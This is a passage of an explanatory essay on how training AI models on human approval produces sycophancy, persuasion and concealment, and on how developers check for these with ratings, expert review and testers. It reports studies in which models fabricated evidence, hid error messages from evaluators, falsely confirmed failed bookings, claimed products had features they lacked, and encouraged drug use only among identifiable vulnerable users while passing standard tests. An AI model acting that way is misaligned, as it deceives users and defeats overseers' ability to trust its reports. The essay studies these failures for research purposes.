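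Conversations with potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than usual. Ratings were lower than usual when the conversation showed that the user had acted on the assistant's advice or value judgement in a way that didn't reflect their own values, for example by sending a message it had written and then regretting it. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations favourably.

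Users who send a message they regret may find out from the recipient's angry reply, but those who form a false belief may never learn that it is false, particularly if they keep discussing it with the assistant that encouraged it. Both groups are probably incomplete, because only a minority of users rate conversations and Anthropic could see only what people wrote to Claude. The low and high ratings also come from different conversations, so they don't show the same person changing their mind, and a later thumbs down wouldn't cancel an earlier thumbs up.

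### Which users notice, and what happens to the average

Users are most likely to notice sycophancy when they know the subject, remember how an earlier version of the model behaved, or have acted on its advice and seen it fail. Someone asking for help with an unfamiliar or painful problem usually has none of this knowledge or experience. Anyone can spot exaggerated praise immediately, though.

Even users who notice sycophancy may have little effect on the ratings. A user who leaves gives no further ratings, and a user who tells the assistant to be critical then rates the more critical replies. Such instructions can work well. Lee describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which telling eight models not to reinforce users' beliefs to please them cut the models' endorsement of delusions by 73.8%. But the better the instruction works, the less reason that user has to complain about the default.

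Suppose 100 people rate an assistant out of 5. Seventy like that it agrees with them and give it 4.5, and 30 dislike it and give it 2, for an average of 3.75. If 20 of the 30 switch to a competitor, the average among the remaining users rises to about 4.2. The assistant hasn't changed, but a developer who looks only at current users' ratings will think it is improving.

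## Persuasion and concealment: when the people judging are misled

Sycophancy appeals to an opinion the user already holds. A model can also win undeserved approval by persuading users to adopt a new opinion, or by withholding a fact that would have changed their rating. Users are even less likely to notice this, because the model doesn't have to say anything that sounds like flattery.

### One task, three ways to please

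Suppose a café owner asks an assistant to add up a year of receipts and tell her whether she can afford a second employee. The correct answer is no, but there are three ways the assistant could say yes and still win her approval.

In sycophancy, the assistant gains approval by confirming a belief. The owner writes that she is fairly sure she can afford it, and the assistant agrees. In persuasion, it gains approval by changing a belief. The owner suspects she can't afford it, and the assistant convinces her that she can by picking out her three best months and quoting an impressive figure about the growth of cafés. In concealment, it gains approval by hiding a failure. The receipts for two bad months failed to load, so the assistant adds up the other ten and presents the total as the whole year's.

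Users often need to be persuaded. If the owner had wrongly believed she could afford to hire, talking her out of it would have been good advice. Persuasion becomes a problem for measurement when it raises approval without raising correctness.

A single reply can involve sycophancy, persuasion and concealment, but each takes a different test to detect. To detect sycophancy, a researcher can pose as an owner with the opposite opinion, ask the same question, and see whether the answer changes. An assistant that argues for the same wrong answer whoever is asking would pass that test, so to detect persuasion, the researcher has to compare people's verdicts with a known right answer. To detect concealment, someone usually has to check the record of what the assistant did, including the error message about the missing months.

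### Convincing evaluators of wrong answers

Training on human judgement could teach a model to persuade if sounding right is easier than being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators and two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests, 34 on average.

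They trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to build a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This was a reasonable substitute for human judgement. In a pilot, evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program, and the reward's correlation with their verdicts was .59, almost as high as the .63 between evaluators.

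Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Wen and colleagues used 250 questions for each dataset.

| | Reading, rewarded by judgements of arguments | Reading, rewarded by Arena votes | Programming |
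| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators of the trained model did worse than chance. The last row includes only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from the trained model failing on different questions.

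Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier. Their comments and the outputs suggest that errors had become harder to spot. Both the original and trained reading models invented evidence. The original's was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes contradicted themselves, while the trained model's invented quotations and statistics supported its answer. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, and its error was easy to locate.

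The programming result is an example of tests and people missing the same faults. Training against two easy tests left faults that easy tests miss, and the evaluators also wrote easy tests.

### The missing story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They first became suspicious when their own trained copies of the reading model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

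One fault was that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument but not the story, so they could not check the argument and could reward only how it sounded. The other was that the code cut off the stories given to the model being trained after about 480 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), when the average story had about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. On those examples, the model could do little except guess and make the guess sound convincing.

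The programming task had a milder version of the second fault. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the Arena reward. They gave both the reward model and the trained model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, while accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

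To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues took the full story away again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But this run also showed no reward hacking, which they define as the reward rising while accuracy falls. That contradicts their summary, which says the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. The missing text seems to have stopped the model from learning to be right, while something else, perhaps the newer model or the reasoning step, kept it from getting worse.

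Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately limited the information, because real judges often can't check a long source. This has some merit, since a 5,000-token story takes perhaps 15 minutes to read and the evaluators had three. But the evaluators had the story and could search it for a suspicious quotation. Time pressure on judges also doesn't explain why the model writing the answers should see less than a tenth of the text. The original paper mentions neither restriction.

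### What remains of both results

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so its observations stand. People approved wrong answers more often after this training, even though they tried hard and had money at stake. The programming result is more reliable than the other two because its faults are milder, though nobody has rerun it. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% comes from the other reading setting, which Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun either. The reward model in that setting also didn't have access to the story.

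The claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect is now much weaker. A competent developer would try to give the reward model the text it needs, and the one corrected rerun suggests that training can then make answers more accurate. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgement, correctness improved and the model misled evaluators far less often.

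The rerun doesn't show how people would judge the 28% of answers that were still wrong. Training could make a model more accurate and also more convincing when it errs. Suppose evaluators approved wrong answers at the rates from the original Arena setting, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, wrong answers that win approval would fall from 24% of all answers to 20%, but human review would become much less useful for catching the remaining errors.

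### Training a model to change minds

Other researchers have rewarded persuasion directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

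For the two Llama models, choosing the best of 12 replies moved opinions 2.32 points further on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points and hardly affected persuasion. Choosing among 12 replies is light optimisation and its effects were small, but they were in a worrying direction.

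The extra false claims were probably a by-product of persuasion, not the reason it worked. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. A prompt asking for facts and evidence persuaded people best, but only 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate under that prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation runs short of true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A developer could therefore try to penalise false claims without expecting to lose much persuasiveness.

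The March version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than a version from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. It dates from the same time as GG, the sycophantic version that OpenAI restored after the April rollback, and may be the same model. OpenAI hasn't published how its training differed, so the comparison can't show that rewarding users' approval caused either change.

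These participants reported their political opinions, not their satisfaction, and a person can change their mind without enjoying it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also notes that most such research covers public policy and uses British or American participants. On policy topics, though, models can be more persuasive than most people without special training. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted opinions 8.2 points more than randomly chosen people did, and 5.6 points more than people selected through a four-round persuasion tournament.

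### Heavier optimisation, simulated audiences

In published experiments of this kind, nobody has trained a model for thousands of steps on how far it changes real people's minds. Researchers who want to study heavier optimisation use another model as the audience.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each prosecutor had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model, and was rewarded almost entirely for increasing the juror's stated probability of conviction. Prosecutors were given a fixed list of evidence, so any evidence not on it could easily be identified as fabricated. With a juror who started out sceptical, 100 steps of training raised the smaller prosecutor's average effect on that probability from 0.49 to 0.86, while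 its fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six.

The same model served as the juror and, with different instructions, as the auditor that counted the fabrications. As an auditor, it found invented evidence in arguments that persuaded it as a juror. People may similarly be convinced by an argument whose fabrications they would find if asked to check each claim against a source.

The trained prosecutors were not always lying in the ordinary sense. When Wei and colleagues asked them whether their own fabricated claims were true, the prosecutors became worse at recognising the fabrications as training went on, even though earlier versions of the model could spot them more easily. Training a prosecutor to detect fabrications didn't reliably make it more honest. The best results came from telling it which tactics were acceptable, showing it some clean examples and penalising bad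 tactics in the reward. Penalising bad tactics requires a person or program to check claims against the evidence during training, which the juror's approval alone doesn't do.

Fabrication rose far more here than inaccuracy did in the political conversations, partly because the optimisation was heavier and the audience was artificial, but also because the tasks differed. A prosecutor who has used all the real evidence can add only invented evidence, while someone arguing about housing policy has many more true facts to choose from.

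El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a more uneven pattern when they trained two models to please simulated customers, voters and social media users. Their most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, was a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of one model's posts. With the same training method and task, the other model's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Across all the models, methods and kinds of misbehaviour, 18 of 20 comparisons showed an increase, but most of the increases were small in absolute terms.

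El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). That model's rate of misrepresentation had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%, so most of its descriptions' added appeal must have come from something other than false claims.

### A failure nobody sees

People persuaded by a bad argument can at least see the argument, but when a model conceals a failure, even a perfectly logical evaluator can reward it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes this mathematically for evaluators who see only part of what an agent did.

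In their main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then a second program, and the evaluator sees only a log. The log shows when the second installation succeeds and normally shows an error when it fails, but the agent can add a short command that discards error messages. If the second program doesn't appear in the log, the agent may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the failure.

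Installing both programs is worth 11 points, stopping after the driver is worth 1, and a visible failure is worth −4. A hidden failure is worse, at $-4 - c$, where $c$ is how much the evaluator minds being misled. Suppose that on seeing a silent log, the evaluator believes with probability $h$ that the agent hid a failure. The evaluator then values the silent log at

$$h(-4-c) + (1-h)\times 1 = 1 - h(5+c).$$

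In this example, $c$ is 1 and the second installation succeeds half the time. The table shows each strategy's average value and its apparent value to a trusting evaluator ($h$ = 10%) and a suspicious one ($h$ = 90%).

| Strategy | True value | Trusting evaluator | Suspicious evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Try, and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 3.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
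| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 | −4.4 |

The trusting evaluator values the silent log at 0.4 points, so hiding errors seems to be worth (11 + 0.4)/2 = 5.7 points. Training on that evaluator's judgements teaches the agent to hide its failures, although hiding them is actually worse than reporting them. Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation. The evaluator read the log correctly and even allowed for some dishonesty.

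The agent benefits from hiding a failure whenever the evaluator prefers a silent log to a visible failure, which happens when $h$ is below $5/(5+c)$, or 83% here. The evaluator would have to strongly suspect that silence means a cover-up before the agent has a reason to be honest.

A suspicious evaluator can also teach the agent the wrong behavior. Suppose the second installation would succeed only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver. To the suspicious evaluator, stopping looks like a hidden failure and scores −4.4, while trying and logging the likely error scores −2.5. The agent therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it tried. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. Their other example is an agent that fills the log with detail the user didn't want to prove that it did the work. They prove that if what happened fully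 determines the record the evaluator sees, and training leads the agent to a strategy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't, that strategy must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

More ratings don't solve this, because the result already assumes an unlimited number. Knowing how the agent behaves would help evaluators. If an agent always hides its errors, a silent log always means failure, and an evaluator who had learned that would score it correctly. Lang and colleagues also tried correcting the training for what the evaluator could and couldn't see. This produced the best strategy in three of four simulated cases, one of them by luck. The correction requires the developer to know what each evaluator believes on seeing a silent log, which is hard to know with real people.

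### The shop assistant that always says yes

A customer asking about a product is in much the same position as the evaluator with the log. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Machine Bullshit* with an AI shop assistant. The assistant could see a table of each product's features, but the customer saw only the prices. The customer asked for a feature, such as a particular kind of screen, and the researchers controlled what the table showed about the cheapest product.

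Researchers compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table showed | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

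The three cases were equally common in this test, so a customer can work out how far to trust a yes. The assistant's table confirmed the feature in 73% of its positive claims before training, but in only 39% afterward. Meanwhile, satisfaction rose considerably, and more than 80% of responses received the highest rating. Anyone who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the assistant had become much better.

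Training didn't seem to have confused the assistant about the products. Liang and colleagues estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and these beliefs changed much less than its claims did. The method is indirect, and those answers may not reflect whatever drives the assistant's sales talk. Still, the assistant had the correct information in its table and contradicted it most of the time.

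The model also more often made statements that were true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before training, such a statement lowered the value of the customer's purchase by about 0.49 on the researchers' scale, other things being equal. After training, the drop was 0.89, larger than the drop from an unsupported claim. A fact-checking program would catch the false claims about features but might miss these misleading statements.

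The effect was much smaller outside the shop. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, four kinds of misleading language each became 8 to 10 percentage points more common, compared with 27 to 58 points in the shop. The people who checked those labels agreed very little about what counted as misleading, so the table of feature claims is stronger evidence. The two models the team trained were small and are now old.

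### Failed bookings and thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave a model the opportunity to agree, persuade and conceal. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they adjusted the model towards responses with good ratings and away from those with bad ones.

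| Situation | What won a thumbs up | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user confides a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it |
| A user asks for political views | Agreement | To endorse even extreme opinions |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
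| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Good news | To say that the booking had gone through |

In the booking task, the user couldn't see the tool's error and tended to give a poor rating when the model mentioned it. Besides falsely confirming bookings, the model learned to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to discourage the user from taking the trip. It asked one user whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

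Most people would not reward an assistant for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated that task with a simulated population in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Short user descriptions gave some indication of which ones did. The model learned to encourage drug use among those users and give everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible, as long as something distinguished them.

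A developer would find this very hard to notice. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none from affected users, and would otherwise typically see two or three odd replies among many good ones. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. The model still encouraged harmful wishes almost as much, but its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer could easily have believed the problem was solved. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model instead discouraged more users from taking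 their trips, which the filter was worse at recognising.

### How much simulated users can tell us

In Williams and colleagues' experiment, language models played all the users and followed instructions about what to reward. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training on such feedback, but not how many people give it. The researchers call the task with the hesitant user unrealistic because trying the harmful behavior always turned out well.

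The booking task depends least on the simulation. It only requires users who can't see the error and are pleased to hear that they have a ticket; they don't have to be gullible. Most would find out eventually, but usually after giving the rating. The result for the 2% of users depends more on the simulation, because those simulated users reacted predictably and always left a rating. Real reactions depend on mood and much else, and at Meta only about one response in 1,000 received a heart. The signal from a small group might therefore be too faint for a model to learn from. A product with hundreds of millions of users could collect enough ratings to make up for that, but nobody outside the companies can check.

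In 2024, Williams and colleagues cited Wen's study as evidence that real people can be misled in a similar way. Carroll, one of those colleagues, later co-wrote the critique that weakened that evidence, though he had no obvious interest in finding fault with it. The critics still accept that training on users' feedback creates an incentive to mislead them, and that this has happened in real products. Their doubts are about ordinary RLHF with paid annotators.

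Distinguishing annotators from users is reasonable. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so only tricks that work on most annotators raise the reward. With users, it has the conversation and sometimes a stored profile, so a trick that works on very few people can still raise the reward if the model can identify them.

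## Qualitative feedback and expert review as a check on the numbers

If a model misleads only 2% of its users, as in one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, their ratings barely affect the average. But a user who writes "it said my flight was booked, and the airline has never heard of me" tells the developer what went wrong and where to look, even if nobody had thought to count false confirmations. Expert reviewers can do the same for faults that most users wouldn't recognise, such as working code that will be hard to maintain. However, it is hard to know how far to trust a few people's impressions.

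### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a direct comparison, because the same code can go through automated tests and a human reviewer. In open-source projects, maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two projects in METR's trial of AI coding tools. The agent, which couldn't see the tests, passed all of them 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged none of them ready to merge.

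| Fault that reviewers found | In the 11 changes that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was good evidence that the core function worked but almost no evidence about anything else. METR estimated that a passing change still needed 26 minutes of human work, about a third of the time the original programmers had taken to do the whole task. However, the sample had only four passing changes. Even if half of all passing changes were good enough to merge, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four were. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects, and they knew that an AI had written the code.

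METR (2026) fixed most of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree about what is good enough, or their standards change. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%.

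After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests, while maintainers would have accepted 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says roughly half of passing changes were unfit to merge, though the adjusted averages put the share closer to two in five.

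The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate could be between about 55% and 81%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. The gap would shrink to about 16 points at 55% and grow to 30 at 81%, so there would still be a gap anywhere in that range.

The maintainers' reasons are more useful than the size of the gap because they give developers findings they could act on that a pass rate doesn't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes also failed to fix the problem properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in that area.

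Tests can also reject valid solutions, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. METR assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the tests. It had checked 27 issues and found only one where a valid solution failed, but it hadn't chosen the issues at random. If such cases are more common than this sample suggests, the real gap is smaller.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. All five models are more than a year old.

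### What maintainers miss

A maintainer's approval doesn't show that a code change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents made to speed up software. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests submitted with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the change helped. Reading code is a poor way to judge its speed, so automated measurement is the better check here.

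*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and found that their odds of needing later fixes were 1.62 times those of human changes in the same projects. At the time of merging, the changes that later needed fixes looked almost the same as the rest. Expert reviewers know more than ordinary users, but they also have to judge before some consequences are visible.

Counting merges can also give an agent credit for other people's work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on a manual reading of 717 pull requests (proposed changes) by agents, argues that outcomes alone are not enough to assess agents. A change may succeed because a reviewer explained how to fix it or because a person edited it. An evaluator can find this help by reading the discussion attached to the change.

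### Blind comparisons by professionals

Expert review can also produce a score. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, such as accountants and nurses. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a professional and the rest by models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beat or tied with the professional's.

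Two experts agreed 71% of the time. To see what that implies, suppose every comparison has a right answer, ties don't occur, and each expert finds the answer with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

which is 71% when $q$ is about 82%. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues did have three experts grade each piece of work. But a majority corrects only errors that the experts don't share. If neat formatting impresses all three, adding a fourth won't help.

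Formatting may have influenced the graders too much. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the original study, at 47.6%, and was strongest on layout and appearance, whereas GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. The Decoder suspects that good design sways the graders even when the content is no better. Some of that influence is legitimate, since a client who orders a slide presentation is paying for its appearance too. The blinding was also imperfect. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

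The experts' written justifications showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to inspect its work, which eliminated the squares and raised the model's win rate by 5 points.

Scores have since risen quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports a rate of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

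### The same model at 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 does far worse on another benchmark that relies on human judgement. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and audio production, which had taken professionals an average of 29 hours each. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the client's brief and the professional's work, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed scoring rubrics, but work could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards. The evaluators therefore judge the work as a whole and justify their verdict in writing.

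The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects at the benchmark's release. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The last two figures correspond to about 20 and 15 projects, too close to rank those models with confidence.

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference between 84.9% and 6.3%. GDPval's tasks are precisely specified and take a professional about seven hours, while many of the freelance projects require 3D, video or other specialist software. The evaluators of the freelance projects also know which work is the professional's, which could make them harsher towards the AI. But many of the failures in the original study, such as corrupted files and videos lasting eight seconds instead of eight minutes, were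 too blatant for harsher judging to matter much. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that both benchmarks use fairly self-contained tasks, so even a very high score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job.

The Remote Labor Index reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work was acceptable. Nearly all of the AI work was unacceptable, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time, so the figure is not evidence of better agreement than GDPval's 71%. The comparisons between two AI systems' work are more informative. Evaluators could favour either one or call them equal, and they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They gave directly opposite verdicts only 5.9% of the time.

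### How many testers it takes

Developers also ask people to try a product freely and report anything that seems wrong. Suppose a problem affects a share $p$ of users and the testers are a random sample of them. Each tester has a probability of $1-p$ of not meeting the problem, so the chance that at least one of $n$ testers meets it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of users affected | 5 testers | 50 testers | 150 testers |
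| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31% | 84% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 64% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 14% |

The first row is the basis of the well-known advice that five people are enough for a usability test. In 1993 Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer found that a typical problem in the projects they studied affected about 31% of test users. The advice works for a confusing menu but fails for a chatbot that behaves badly with one person in 50. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million users would behave badly with 2 million of them.

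Testers don't notice and report every problem they encounter. If only a quarter of those who encounter the 2% problem report it, $p$ is effectively 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of 150 testers reports it falls from 95% to 53%. Flattery is probably underreported in this way, because people who receive it often think they deserve it.

A company's own staff aren't a random sample of its users either. If a model behaves dangerously only with people in a mental health crisis, and no tester is in one or imitates one, more testers like them won't reveal the problem. Experts can do better than the formula suggests because they can deliberately look for failures. A psychiatrist writing to the model as a patient with delusions might find in an hour what hundreds of ordinary testers would miss.

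### The evaluator effect

Experts who watch the same test also notice different things. Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen called this the evaluator effect in a 2001 review of 11 usability studies. They measured agreement between two evaluators by dividing the number of problems both found by the number at least one of them found. If two evaluators list 10 problems each and have four in common, they have found 16 different problems and their agreement is 25%. Average agreement in the studies ranged from 5% to 65%.

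In one study, four evaluators watched the same recordings of four people using a program. Together they listed 93 problems, of which only 20% were on all four lists and 46% were on just one. Such disagreement occurred among experts as well as novices, and for severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

A problem that only one evaluator reports may be a false alarm or a real fault that the others overlooked. Agreement figures don't show which it is, but a developer can often find out by replaying the recording or repeating the request. Disagreement therefore does less damage to a list of specific faults than to an overall verdict. But it also means that a fifth evaluator would very likely have added to the 93 problems, and that one expert's failure to find a fault is weak evidence that the product has none.

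### Who complains and who stays silent

Developers can hear from many more people through complaints than through any test, but only from those who choose to complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that an unhappy customer can complain or leave. He observed that those who care most about quality are often the first to leave if they have a good alternative, so the company loses the critics who could have helped it most.

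The number of complaints also depends on how easily people notice a fault. Suppose a chatbot has two faults that each affect 10,000 users, and 5% of those who notice a fault write in. The company receives 400 complaints about the chatbot losing files, which 80% of affected users notice, but only 10 about bad medical advice, which 2% notice. A support team that works through complaints in order of volume will deal with the lost files first, although the bad advice may do far more harm.

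Some of the people worst affected are delighted with the product, so a company that reads only complaints would miss messages like the admiring emails that worried OpenAI's leaders in March 2025.

### When the numbers look good and testers are worried

OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and the testers were right. Even so, whether a company should stop a launch because someone has a bad feeling about it depends on how likely the worry is to be right, and on how much harm would come from launching a bad update or holding back a good one.

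Let $q$ be the probability that an update has a serious fault, given that its scores are good and its testers are worried. Holding back a good update is a false alarm and costs $F$, which includes the delay and whatever users would have gained. Launching a faulty one is a miss and costs $M$. Holding the update back is the better choice when $qM > (1-q)F$, or

$$q > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a false alarm and a missed problem are equally harmful, a worry must be more likely right than wrong to justify acting on it. A 5% probability is enough if missing the problem would do 20 times as much harm.

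The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work over 100 updates with good scores. Five have a serious fault. Testers worry about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the rest.

| | Testers worried | Testers not worried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious fault | 3 | 2 |
| No serious fault | 14 | 81 |

Acting on the testers' warnings is better than ignoring them, even though 14 of the 17 are wrong and managers could easily stop listening. With a miss 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, ignoring every warning leads to 5 misses, or 100 units of harm, while acting on every warning leads to 14 false alarms and 2 misses, or 54 units. Acting is better as long as a miss is more than about five times as harmful as a false alarm.

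This result depends on testers being four times as likely to worry about a faulty update as about a good one. If they worried about half of the faulty updates and half of the good ones, a warning would carry no information. AI companies don't publish these rates, and famous cases are a poor substitute because people remember the overruled tester who was right. A company could estimate the rates by recording every warning, including those it overruled without anything going wrong.

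A vague worry deserves more weight when the scores don't measure the quality in question. A sound arithmetic test should usually be enough to check testers' sense that a model has become worse at arithmetic, but high mathematics scores don't show whether its tone is slightly off. The case for a veto is also stronger when the harm would be hard to reverse. OpenAI could restore an older model within days, but a rollback doesn't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed.

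A company can often pause a launch for a few days, which is much less disruptive than cancelling it, so weaker evidence can justify a pause. The testers can use the time to collect the conversations that bothered them, and other people can compare replies from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. This may turn "slightly off" into a specific finding, such as that the new version praises business plans the old one criticised. If nobody can tell the versions apart, there is much less reason to worry. Without such a comparison, testers could also veto a new version merely because they are used to the old one.

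### When an automated judge does the reading

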